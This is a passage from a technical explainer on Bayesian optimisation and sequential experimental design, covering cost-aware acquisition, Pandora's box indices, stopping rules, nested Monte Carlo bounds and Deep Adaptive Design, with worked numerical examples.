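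If 1.5 were the only peak height used in the calculation, alloy Q would score 0.29 bits, R 0.06 and P almost zero. P's prediction is so narrow that a value near 1.5 is already nearly impossible, so knowing the peak would hardly change that prediction. With a single value of $y_*$, the rule always picks the same candidate as probability of improvement with $y_*$ as the target, and as an upper confidence bound with a particular multiplier. Wang and Jegelka found that their method usually located good designs at least as fast as the older entropy searches, with far less computation. The older searches are worth their computing time mainly when each experiment is very expensive.

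### Unrelated options

All these surrogates rely on similar designs having similar outcomes. With ten unrelated drugs, testing one may provide no information about the others. Choosing one of them after a fixed number of trials is called best-arm identification, because the theory grew out of problems about slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The aim is to minimize simple regret, the gap between the option finally chosen and the best one. Results during testing don't count toward simple regret, so testing a probable runner-up can be worthwhile if it might change the final choice.

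An example in Guha's (2026) *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* shows how much regret can be unavoidable. Suppose each of 100 options has a 1% chance of working, and one trial shows whether an option works. With 50 trials, the best policy tests 50 options and, if all fail, picks an untested one. It ends with a working option 40% of the time. Someone who already knew which options worked would succeed 63% of the time, because in the other cases none do. The budget causes the 23-point gap, so Guha compares policies with the best one possible under the same budget.

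Finding that policy is generally intractable, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of options. Guha's method first solves an easier problem, in which each option has its own testing plan and the limits on trials and selections need to hold only on average. It then ranks the options by expected payoff relative to how much of those limits they use, and carries out the plans in that order. It stops when a plan selects its option. If the budget runs out in the middle of a plan, it selects the option being tested. This method guarantees at least 43% of the best policy's expected payoff. A more elaborate version has a guarantee that approaches 63% when payoffs are bounded and the budget is large enough relative to the payoff at stake.

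### Many inputs

Bayesian optimisation has traditionally worked best with fewer than about 20 inputs, by Frazier's estimate. The regret bound gives one indication of why. Without constants and the factor $\beta_T$, the bound on average regret after 1,000 measurements is about 0.2 with one input and over 1,000 with ten. The ten-input bound is too large to be useful for a function whose values are of order 1.

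The surrogate model is the main problem when there are many inputs. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, point out that distances between random points in a unit cube grow with the square root of the number of inputs, $D$. The average squared distance is $D/6$, so with a lengthscale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of $e^{-D/3}$. This is 0.51 for two inputs and 0.0003 for 24. In their calculation with 24 inputs, even 5,000 measurements were practically independent, so the model could predict almost nothing about the space between them.

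Hvarfner and colleagues proved that EI responds by searching close to the best measurement so far if the measurements are effectively independent and the best one is above the model's mean. Many researchers had believed that it would explore the uncertain edges of the space instead. If the best measurement is one standard deviation above the mean, the next design must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with it. With the same lengthscale, that puts the next design within 0.55 of the current best, whereas random points in 24 dimensions are typically 2 apart.

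Their remedy is to scale the prior on the lengthscale with $\sqrt{D}$, which favours smoother functions as inputs are added and stops typical correlations from vanishing. With this change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation beat specialised methods on several realistic problems, some with thousands of inputs. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler surrogate, a linear model, on problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs and 1,000 measurements. An ordinary linear model sends the search to the corners of the space, but after they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, it matched the best existing methods. It was less accurate than a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel at random points, but about as accurate at the points the search went on to choose. So a surrogate can be good enough for finding the best design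 even if it describes the function as a whole rather poorly. Doumont and colleagues suggest that this is because the searches are local, though they regard the explanation as incomplete.

Gaussian processes usually have a separate lengthscale for each input, and a few measurements can't determine them all. Ten measurements form only 45 pairs, so with more than 45 inputs, some changes to the lengthscales alter predictions at unmeasured points without changing the fit to the data. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, therefore fitted one shared lengthscale. This often found better designs, even when the inputs had different scales, but separate lengthscales did better when the differences were strongest.

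The scaled prior still assumes that the function varies in a similar way everywhere. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that this prior did much worse than a mixture of several Gaussian processes on functions that behave differently in different regions, including some with only six to ten inputs.

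## Experiments with different prices, and when to stop

The selection rules described so far mostly treat every experiment as equally expensive. But a long training run can cost a hundred times as much as a short one, and the budget is usually an amount of money or time, not a number of measurements. The obvious fix is to divide each experiment's score by its price and run the experiment with the highest ratio.

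This goes wrong even with the two tests for the faulty device. Suppose test A costs 5 units, test B costs 1, and the budget is 5. At even odds, A gives 0.531 bits, or 0.106 per unit, and B gives 0.119 per unit, so the rule picks B. A second run of B adds only 0.100 bits, less per unit than A, but the remaining 4 units are not enough for a run of A. Following the rule therefore means running B five times for a total of 0.447 bits, when a single run of A would have given 0.531.

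Dividing by cost is easier to justify when values add up, as they do when packing a knapsack. The packer can add items in order of value per kilogram until nothing more fits, or take only the most valuable item that fits. The better of these two loads is always worth at least half as much as the best possible one. In Bayesian optimisation, values don't add up, because ten mediocre designs are worth only as much as the best of them. Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, proved that expected improvement (EI) and EI per unit of cost can both do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

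Their proof builds on examples like this one. An experimenter has 100 units to spend, and the best result so far is 0. One design costs all 100 units, and its value has a predicted mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A hundred other designs cost 1 unit each, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. All the values are independent. The expensive design has an EI of 3.99, or 0.04 per unit, while each cheap one has 0.08 per unit. The ratio rule therefore tests a cheap design first, which leaves too little budget for the expensive one. Testing all hundred cheap designs gains about 0.5 on average, an eighth of the expensive design's expected gain. If the budget, the number of cheap designs, and the expensive design's price and standard deviation are all ten times larger, the rule gains only about a sixtieth of what the expensive design would on average.

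Ignoring cost can be just as bad. If the hundred cheap designs had a standard deviation of 9, plain EI would still spend the whole budget on the expensive one, for an expected gain of 3.99. Spending it on the cheap ones would give an expected gain of about 22.6.

Another option is to subtract the price from the score, but both must then be in the same units. Haltia and colleagues, whose program chooses between running an experiment and questioning an expert, considered subtraction and rejected it. Under a fixed budget, subtraction can favour an expensive action with a poor return per unit spent. A compromise called cost cooling divides EI by the price raised to a power that falls from 1 to 0 as the money runs out, so the preference for cheap experiments is strongest at the start.

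Astudillo and colleagues instead simulate up to four steps ahead. They treat prices as unknown until the experiments have been run, and use a second surrogate model to predict them. Their method generally did well on eight problems against EI, EI per unit of cost and cost cooling. EI did worst on some problems and one of the ratio rules did worst on others, so neither was a safe default. The four-step method took between 42 seconds and 7 minutes to make each choice, whereas a single evaluation in one of the problems took 2 to 10 hours.

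### Pandora's boxes

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves one version of the problem exactly. A searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes. Each has its own opening fee and holds a reward drawn independently from a known distribution. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the largest reward she has found. Her goal is to maximise the expected value of that reward minus the total fees.

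Weitzman gives each box an index $g$, which depends on nothing but that box. It is the size of a guaranteed reward that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x; g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(x) - g)\big] = c(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the reward in box $x$ and $c(x)$ is the fee to open it. She should always open the closed box with the highest index, and stop once the best reward she has found is at least as high as every remaining index.

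Suppose a box holds a reward $R$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty. The equation becomes $p(R - g) = c$, so $g = R - c/p$. For three such boxes:

| Box | Reward | Probability | Fee | Index | EI per unit of fee at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 3 |

The last two columns rank the boxes in opposite orders. If Pandora follows the index, she opens box 3 first, then box 1 if box 3 was empty, and then box 2 if box 1 was empty too. Her average net gain is 7.81. If she follows the ratio, she opens box 2 first and usually finds the 6, but she keeps searching because 6 is below the other two indices. With the same stopping test, her average net gain is only 7.52. The average reward is 9.93 either way, but she pays an average of 2.41 in fees under the ratio rule and 2.13 under the index rule.

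Weitzman's proof is long and technical. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) credits Robert Kleinberg and colleagues with a new interpretation of the rule, almost forty years later, and their argument is short:

1. By the definition of the index, the fee equals the average amount by which the box's contents exceed $g$. Paying the fee therefore costs Pandora the same, on average, as opening the box for free and giving up anything above $g$.
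2. On those terms, a box she keeps is worth at most its contents capped at $g$, and any excess she gives up from a box she doesn't keep is a pure loss. So no policy can average more than the expected value of the largest capped reward.
3. Opening by index reaches this limit. If a box holds more than its own index, the reward also exceeds every index still to come, so Pandora stops and keeps it. She never gives up an excess from a box she leaves behind, and when she stops, no closed box can have a higher capped reward.

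For the three boxes, the capped rewards are 8, 5.44 and 20, and the expected value of the largest is 7.81, the same as the index policy's average.

The best order can be counterintuitive. In Weitzman's example, a company can pay 15 to develop a technology that will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Another costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average, the lower price and the smaller risk. Without the development delays in Weitzman's version, the indices are 70 and 140, so the company should try the riskier one first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* points out that a searcher who opens the safer option first will go on to the riskier one whatever the first result is. That searcher always pays both fees, while one who starts with the riskier option avoids the fee of 15 one time in five.

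The ratio rule is exactly right when every box could hold the same reward, because the index order is then the order of success probability per unit of fee. Weitzman notes that this order was already known to be the best way to look for a lost object.

### Using the index when designs are related

Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, among them that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. The surrogate models of Bayesian optimisation break that assumption. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) nevertheless used the index as an acquisition function in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*. At each step, they use the Gaussian process's current prediction for each design $x$ to solve $\mathrm{EI}(x; g) = \lambda c(x)$ for $g$, then measure the design with the highest $g$. EI falls steadily as $g$ rises, so a simple one-dimensional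 search solves the equation. $\lambda$ puts prices into the same units as results, and a larger $\lambda$ suits a smaller budget.

The index rule and the ratio rule choose differently between alloys P and Q, whose EIs are 0.040 and 0.115. Suppose testing P costs the equivalent of 0.01 units of strength and testing Q costs 0.05. P's EI is 4.0 times its price and Q's is 2.3 times, so the ratio rule tests P. But P's index is 1.09 and Q's is 1.25, so the index rule tests Q, which, unlike P, might be strong enough to end the search.

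When $\lambda$ is small, the index is approximately

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sigma}{\lambda c}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. This is an upper confidence bound with a multiplier that falls as the price rises, so the rule explores less where exploring is expensive.

On random functions with 8 or 16 inputs, the index usually did at least about as well as the best EI-based rule. It also matched or beat every alternative on a pest-control problem with 25 inputs and a simulated lunar landing with 12, even when all experiments cost the same. But the EI-based rules did best on an object-pushing task for a robot, and they beat the index with a fixed $\lambda$ on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley and few local optima. A version of the index that halves $\lambda$ whenever Pandora would have stopped was more dependable,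 and came second on the robot task.

These results fit the way the index works, since it uses past measurements to predict each design's result but ignores what a new measurement would reveal about neighbouring designs. That omission matters less when the main decision is which of several distant regions to try, as it often is with many inputs or many peaks. But with 32 inputs and equal prices, Xie and colleagues found that no method beat random search.

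### When to stop

The classical stopping rule applies when a test can be repeated to decide between two hypotheses. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect supplies with fewer tests. Wald's sequential test continues until the odds of one hypothesis against the other pass an upper or a lower limit. With test A, each "faulty" reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "sound" reading divides them by 9.

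Suppose the device's owner will accept an error rate of up to 2%. With test A, the owner can stop when one kind of reading leads the other by two, which puts the odds at 81 to 1 and the error rate at 1.2%. This takes 2.44 runs on average, while a majority vote over a fixed number of runs needs five. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

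With test B, the lead has to be five, which takes 12.1 runs on average. At prices of 5 and 1, reaching the target costs about 12 units with either test, although B was clearly the worse choice on a budget of only 5 units.

Pandora's stopping rule covers a different case, where the searcher wants the best option and the experiments have different prices. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) end a search when no design's EI over the best result so far exceeds its price. The same test works whether the program chooses designs by index or by EI divided by price, since a design's index is above the best result exactly when its EI is above its price. The user has to supply an exchange rate between price and improvement. Someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds of computing to raise accuracy by one percentage point values a second at 0.00001 in accuracy.

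They proved that the expected total loss, meaning the shortfall from the best design plus all the costs, is then no higher than if the search had stopped after the first measurement. This guarantee is modest, but they report that many other combinations of selection rule and stopping rule fail to meet it in practice.

They also compared seven stopping rules on tuning a neural network's settings for 35 datasets. Depending on the exchange rate, their rule was among the best three on 21 to 26 datasets when paired with the index and on 24 to 28 when paired with EI per unit of cost. A rule ranked at random would average 15. In a second benchmark, on choosing the sizes of a network's layers, simpler rules such as stopping after five measurements without improvement did better on two of three image datasets. Their rule can also trigger too early, while the surrogate model is still changing a lot,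 so they did not let it stop the search during the first 20 measurements.

A rule that compares only the next experiment's value with its price can stop too early. The owner who gains 1 by withdrawing a faulty device and loses 19 by withdrawing a sound one gets no benefit from a single run of test A. If each run costs 0.05 in the same units, a rule that looks one run ahead stops immediately. But the owner could run A once, run it again only if the first reading is "faulty", and withdraw the device if the second is also "faulty". This plan nets 0.235 on average.

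Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, state that for any given way of choosing designs, it is best to stop exactly when the reward from stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. The owner's reward for stopping is 0 and the value of continuing is 0.235, so the owner should continue. To calculate the value of continuing, one works backwards from the last experiment the budget allows. The value of each possible state of knowledge is the larger of the reward for stopping there and the average value of the states the next experiment could lead to.

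Drug trials have used a rule of this kind. Cheng and Huan describe a "terminator" that Donald Berry and colleagues designed for trials comparing several doses. It determined whether to abandon the drug, keep looking for the right dose or move on to a confirmatory trial, and the trial's managers could look up the decision in a table.

In Cheng and Huan's own problems, the reward is the information gained minus the cost of the experiments. The simplest problem has one unknown number with a bell-shaped prior, and each outcome is that number multiplied by a chosen setting, plus noise. If each experiment costs 0.25, the expected reward from stopping after one, two, three or four experiments is 1.95, 2.05, 2.00 and 1.89, so two is best. A common alternative is to stop when the reward passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.8, one simulated run stopped after the first experiment and missed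 larger rewards later, while another never reached 1.8 and continued past its best point. The two runs stopped at different times only by chance, because in this problem the outcomes don't affect how much can be learned from the next experiment.

In a second problem, where the outcomes do matter, they trained a neural network to estimate the value of continuing. The resulting rule stopped after about one experiment, while a threshold of 1.6 led to about two and a lower reward. These comparisons show that a badly placed threshold does poorly, and one tuned to each problem would probably come closer. Wald's test also uses a pair of fixed thresholds, which are optimal because the same experiment is always available at the same price, so the value of continuing depends only on the odds.

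The learned rule had its own failure in a third problem, where a moving sensor searches for the source of a pollutant and each move determines where the sensor can go next. Early in training, the network chose poor moves, learned little from them, and underestimated the value of continuing. It then stopped early, so it never collected the later measurements that would have corrected the estimate. Cheng and Huan avoided this by forcing long searches at first and phasing in the stopping rule. When each measurement cost 0.5, this lengthened the average search from about 2.4 measurements to just over 3 and substantially raised the reward. At a cost of 0.8, the two training methods ended with similar rewards.

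### Cheap approximations

Experiments often have a cheaper version, such as a coarse simulation, a short training run or a small batch. Choosing between the cheap and expensive versions is called multi-fidelity optimisation. The knowledge gradient can compare the two directly.

For the engineer deciding between a known alloy and an uncertain one, a laboratory test with a noise of 0.4 had a knowledge gradient of 0.072. Suppose a simulation has a noise of 1.2 and costs a fifth as much. Its knowledge gradient is 0.029, about twice that of the laboratory test per unit of cost, so an engineer following the ratio rule would choose the simulation. But five simulations, which cost the same as one laboratory test, have a combined value of only 0.058, less than the test's 0.072.

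That calculation also assumes that each simulation errs independently. A simulator that leaves out some of the physics will make the same error each time, and then the second to fifth runs add nothing. Multi-fidelity models therefore have to represent this shared error as well as random noise. In 2000 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating the accurate result as a multiple of the cheap one plus a correction that varies smoothly with the design. Running both versions on a few designs shows how large the correction is, and the cheap version can then explore the rest. The ratio rule can already lead to a budget spent on cheap runs that reveal little about the real target, and a wrong model creates the same danger. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work on tuning machine-learning models that describes this outcome as especially undesirable when the model is misspecified.

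### What a label costs

Active learning studies usually report how many labels a method saves, but the time an annotator spends per label can vary widely. For example, annotators may have to mark each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Long sentences contain more uncertain words, so a score that adds up the uncertainty over a sentence ranks them higher, but they also take longer to mark. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) found that the best selection method for this task depends on how cost is measured. They therefore used a model of annotation time to convert their results into hours, and found that active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy on a standard collection of English text. They considered their case for measuring cost more important than this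 saving.

Also in 2008, Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland studied how long real annotators took on four datasets. In some datasets, the time per example varied so much that methods ignoring it did no better than random selection. The time also depended on the annotator and included chance delays such as interruptions. A regression model could sometimes predict it accurately from simple features of the example after seeing only a few cases, and did better than a rule based on length alone. However, choosing examples by informativeness divided by annotation time was not reliably better than random selection on several language tasks, even when the learner knew the true times.

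### Pilot runs for scaling laws

AI developers face the problem at a much larger scale. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Developers fit it to many small training runs and use it to plan a few very large ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, point out that one influential law was based on more than 400 runs, and that fitting and checking a law can cost millions of dollars.

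Their method, SL², picks training runs one at a time from a list of possible ones, each with a known price. The aim is accurate prediction for large, expensive models, and the precision of the formula's coefficients matters only as far as it helps with that. Fitting a scaling law often gives several quite different sets of coefficients that match the small runs about equally well but disagree about large ones. SL² keeps them all, each with a probability and a local estimate of its uncertainty. A candidate run scores for the expected fall in two quantities, the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits, both measured on the large models of interest:

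$$S(x) = \frac{\Delta V_{\text{within}}(x) + \Delta V_{\text{between}}(x)}{c(x)^{0.4}}$$

The exponent reduces the effect of price, so a run that costs 100 times as much needs to be only 6.3 times as useful to get the same score. Before using the score, the method buys the cheapest runs, 2.5 for each coefficient in the formula, and counts their cost towards the budget.

Li and colleagues tested this on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, using training runs that already existed. They measured accuracy on the large models with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and counted anything below −1 as −1. Averaging their results over the eight groups gives:

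| Method | 1% of total cost | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D-optimality | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prediction variance on the large models | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

In two of the groups, run costs varied less, and the budgets were 20%, 35% and 50%. Fitting the law to every run gave an average of 0.71, so SL² did better with about a tenth of the cost in most groups. Using less data can help because the formulas are only approximately right, and a fit to all the runs has to match many small ones, where the trend may differ from the trend at large scale. Avoiding cheap runs alone doesn't explain the gain, since a fit to the more expensive half averaged 0.61.

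The fourth row uses the same kind of target as I-optimality, with a single best fit instead of several. It comes within 0.04 of SL² at every budget, so most of the saving seems to come from targeting the predictions that matter. Keeping several fits helped a little on average and more in some cases, where the best fit to the small runs extrapolated badly.

Li and colleagues also varied the exponent on price. Dividing by the full price gave 0.12, 0.55 and 0.68 at the three budgets, worse than the softer penalty each time. Ignoring price gave −0.35 and 0.36 at the two smaller budgets but 0.76 at the largest, better than dividing by the full price. The best exponent they tried was 0.25, slightly below the one they had used throughout.

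The method scores one run at a time and doesn't plan how to spend the rest of the budget. It may also be unreliable if performance changes abruptly at a scale the pilot runs don't reach and the formula doesn't allow for such a change.

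## Planning several experiments ahead

Scoring one experiment at a time can miss a pair that is useful only together. Suppose the owner still thinks the device is equally likely to be sound or faulty, has time for two steps, and has no access to test A. Test B is right 70% of the time. There is also an instrument that is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability, because the sign of its output was wired at random. The owner can calibrate it by running it on a reference device known to be sound.

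A reading alone gives 0 bits about the device, because it shows "faulty" half the time in either state. A calibration alone also gives 0 bits, because it concerns only the wiring. Together they determine the device's state, which gives 1 bit. Greedy selection runs test B first, since B scores 0.119 bits and the others score 0. The ranking is the same at the second step, so it runs B again and ends with 0.219 bits. A larger budget doesn't fix this, because a reading and a calibration each still score 0 however often B has run. Greedy selection therefore never uses the instrument, and ten runs of B give only 0.68 bits. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection requires diminishing returns, so it doesn't apply here.

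One possible fix is to count information about the wiring too. The calibration and the reading then score 1 bit each, and greedy selection runs both. But with ten such instruments, calibrating any of them would score 1 bit, and greedy selection might use both steps to calibrate two different ones.

Milder versions of the problem are common. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for a signal source on a line, with two noisy measurements and a bell-shaped prior centred on 0. The signal depends only on the distance to the source. Greedy selection measures at 0 first, which by symmetry can't show which side the source is on, so it has to guess a side for the second measurement. A policy that plans both steps measures first at about −0.4 and then searches to the right of that point. Its first measurement gives slightly less information than the greedy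 one, but its two measurements together give more.

### Averages inside averages

The owner can find the right plan by listing all the two-step plans. In most real problems, it is hard to score even a single experiment. The second form of the EIG contains $p(y \mid \xi)$, the probability of an outcome averaged over all hypotheses, and the program needs this average separately for every outcome it considers. The standard remedy, nested Monte Carlo, estimates both averages by random sampling:

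$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p(y_n \mid \theta_n, \xi) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,m}, \xi)\right)\right]$$

The program draws $N$ hypotheses $\theta_n$ from the prior and simulates an outcome $y_n$ for each. For each outcome, it then draws $M$ new hypotheses $\theta_{n,m}$ to estimate the outcome's overall probability.

The inner average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, so the EIG estimate is too high on average. For test A at even odds, the true value is 0.531 bits. With $M = 1$, the estimate averages 1.27 bits, which is more than the owner's entire uncertainty. With $M = 100$, the average is about 0.005 bits too high.

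Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analysed such estimators. For experimental design, the mean squared error is of order

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}$$

The first term comes from sampling a limited number of outcomes, and the second is the square of the bias. The estimate takes $T = NM$ evaluations of the likelihood, and the best split makes $M$ proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The typical error then shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for an ordinary average, so reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much computation instead of 100 times. If an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, estimating the probability of each outcome once and reusing it avoids the nesting.

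Planning ahead adds more layers of averaging, because the value of a first experiment depends on the best second experiment after each possible outcome, and the value of the second depends on the third. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) shows that with $D$ averages nested inside the outermost one, the typical error shrinks only as $T^{-1/(D+2)}$, where $T$ is the total computation. Each extra layer therefore multiplies by ten the computation needed to reduce the error to a tenth.

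### Bounds that are easier to compute

Later methods replace the inner average with something a program can fit once and reuse. One is a fitted approximation $q(\theta \mid y)$ to the posterior, often a neural network that takes an outcome and returns probabilities for the hypotheses. For any $q$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) \ge H[p(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}\big[\log q(\theta \mid y)\big]$$

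The two sides are equal if $q$ is the true posterior. For test A, the true posterior assigns probability 0.9 to the state that the reading indicates. If $q$ assigns it 0.8, the bound is 0.478 bits instead of 0.531. Training $q$ to raise the bound therefore improves the approximation. *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2022) notes that the sampling error shrinks at the ordinary rate because there is no inner average.

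*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) divides the remaining error into sampling noise, incomplete training, and the limits of the family $q$ is chosen from. More computation reduces the first two but not the third. A hybrid method removes the third by using $q$ only to choose better hypotheses for the inner average of the nested estimator. According to *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019), its estimate is an upper bound that approaches the true value as the number of hypotheses grows, even if $q$ can't represent the posterior.

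The contrastive bound needs no fitted network. The program draws a hypothesis $\theta_0$, simulates an outcome $y$ from it, and draws $L$ other hypotheses from the prior as contrasts:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta_0, \xi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(y \mid \theta_\ell, \xi)}\right]$$

The sum includes $\theta_0$, which tends to give the outcome a high likelihood because it generated that outcome. This makes the denominator too large on average and the score too small. Leaving $\theta_0$ out gives the nested estimator, which is too large, so the two estimators bracket the true value on average. For test A, they give 0.27 and 1.27 bits with one contrast, and 0.526 and 0.536 bits with 100. The ratio can never exceed $L+1$, so the lower bound can't exceed $\log(L+1)$. It therefore needs more than 1,000 contrasts to reach 10 bits.

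### Training a policy before the experiment

An adaptive experimenter who uses these bounds still has to update the posterior and search for a new design after every outcome. This can take minutes or hours, which is too slow for a survey that adapts its next question while the participant waits. Foster and colleagues' method, Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), avoids this delay by training a neural network before the experiment. The network serves as a policy that picks each design based on the earlier designs and outcomes.

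The method depends on a simplification. The information gained at each step is a fall in entropy, and the end of one fall is the start of the next. Added over $T$ steps, all the intermediate entropies cancel, and only the first and the last remain. For a policy $\pi$ that produces a history $h_T$, the total expected information is

$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi) - \log p(h_T \mid \pi)\big]$$

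This is the ordinary EIG with the whole history in place of a single outcome. The program never computes an intermediate posterior, and a policy scores higher for including a step that helps only later. By this measure, calibrating and then reading gains 1 bit in expectation, and running B twice gains 0.219 bits.

The training repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta_0$ from the prior.
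2. Let the network choose a design, simulate the outcome under $\theta_0$, add both to the history, and continue until the history has $T$ experiments.
3. Draw $L$ contrasting hypotheses and calculate how probable the whole history is under each.
4. Compute the contrastive bound for the history.
5. Adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the bound.

During the real experiment, the network only has to process the history once to choose each design. Foster and colleagues also proved that the best next design doesn't depend on the order of past experiments if the outcomes are independent once the hypothesis is known. Their network therefore encodes each pair of design and outcome separately, adds up the codes, and calculates the next design from the sum.

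In the main experiment, two hidden sources lie in a plane, and each gives off a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. The policy chooses 30 places to measure the combined signal, and each measurement is noisy. The results are lower and upper bounds on the total information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time to choose 30 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
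| Random positions | 8.30 | 8.32 | – |
| Best fixed plan | 8.84 | 8.91 | – |
| Greedy selection, recomputed at each step | 8.78 | 9.06 | 8,963 seconds |
| DAD | 10.93 | 12.38 | 0.05 seconds |

The trained policy explores in a spiral until it detects a strong signal, then takes several measurements close together. Sixteen separately trained networks had almost the same average score.

Greedy selection did no better than a fixed plan here, which is odd because adapting to the signal should help a great deal. Foster and colleagues point out that the greedy method has to approximate the posterior after every outcome, and that a poor approximation leads to poor designs. So the table doesn't show how much of DAD's lead comes from planning ahead and how much from avoiding that approximation. On a smaller problem, choosing the four times at which to count infected individuals, DAD gained 2.11 nats,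 greedy selection 2.08 and a fixed plan 2.02.

A third test used a standard psychology question, whether someone would prefer a given sum today or £100 after a given delay. Over 20 questions, DAD gained 5.02 nats of information, and an adaptive method designed for this problem gained 4.45. DAD took 0.09 seconds to choose them all, and the other method took 25 seconds.

The original DAD needs a formula for the likelihood and continuous designs, because training follows the slope of the bound with respect to each design. It can't choose from a list of drugs, for example. *MD-BED* (Hedman, 2026) extends DAD to teams of experimenters who each see only their own results.

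### The same problem as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a series of choices. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a reward for each move. The probabilities must depend only on the current state and action. In experimental design, the actions are the designs, and the reward is the information gained. Huan and colleagues divide the state into a belief state, which is the current posterior, and a physical state, which holds anything else that affects the available experiments or their outcomes. For ANDiE, the physical state would include the temperature, since ANDiE can only warm the sample. Stopping can be another action, as in Cheng and Huan's learned stopping rule.

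The best policy follows from a recursion. Let $V_t(s)$ be the most information obtainable from step $t$ onward in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state after the next outcome:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{\xi}\Big\{\mathrm{EIG}(\xi; s) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

The value after the last step is zero, so one can work backwards. If the instrument is calibrated with one step left, the owner's best action is a reading, worth 1 bit. After a first run of B, the best second step is another run of B, worth 0.100 bits. At the first step, calibration is therefore worth 0 + 1 = 1 bit and test B is worth 0.119 + 0.100 = 0.219 bits. Real problems have too many possible posteriors for this calculation, so researchers use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error on simulated episodes.

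Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this without computing posteriors. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws a true hypothesis $\theta_0$, which the policy doesn't see, and $L$ contrasts. The state contains a summary of the history and a list of numbers $C_{t,\ell}$, each of which is the likelihood of all the outcomes so far under hypothesis $\theta_\ell$. If $S_t$ is the sum of that list after step $t$, the reward for the step is

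$$r_t = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid \theta_0, \xi_t)}{S_t / S_{t-1}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the new outcome averaged over the hypotheses, with more weight on those that explained the earlier outcomes well.

The rewards in an episode add up to the contrastive score for its whole history, so a policy that maximises total reward also maximises DAD's objective.

In principle, the program could give the whole score as a single reward at the end. *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) shows that stepwise and final rewards are also equivalent for D-optimality. But the choice between them makes a large difference to training. On the two-source problem, Blau and colleagues' policy reached a lower bound of 11.73 nats with stepwise rewards and 9.79 with a final reward, because a single reward after 30 steps doesn't show which choices led to it.

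Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the reward, not its slope, so the designs can be chosen from a list and the simulator can contain abrupt switches. However, this version still requires a likelihood that the program can evaluate. The policy makes partly random choices during training, which helps it find good designs far from its starting point.

| Problem (lower bounds in nats) | Greedy, recomputed | DAD | Reinforcement learning |
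|---|---|---|---|
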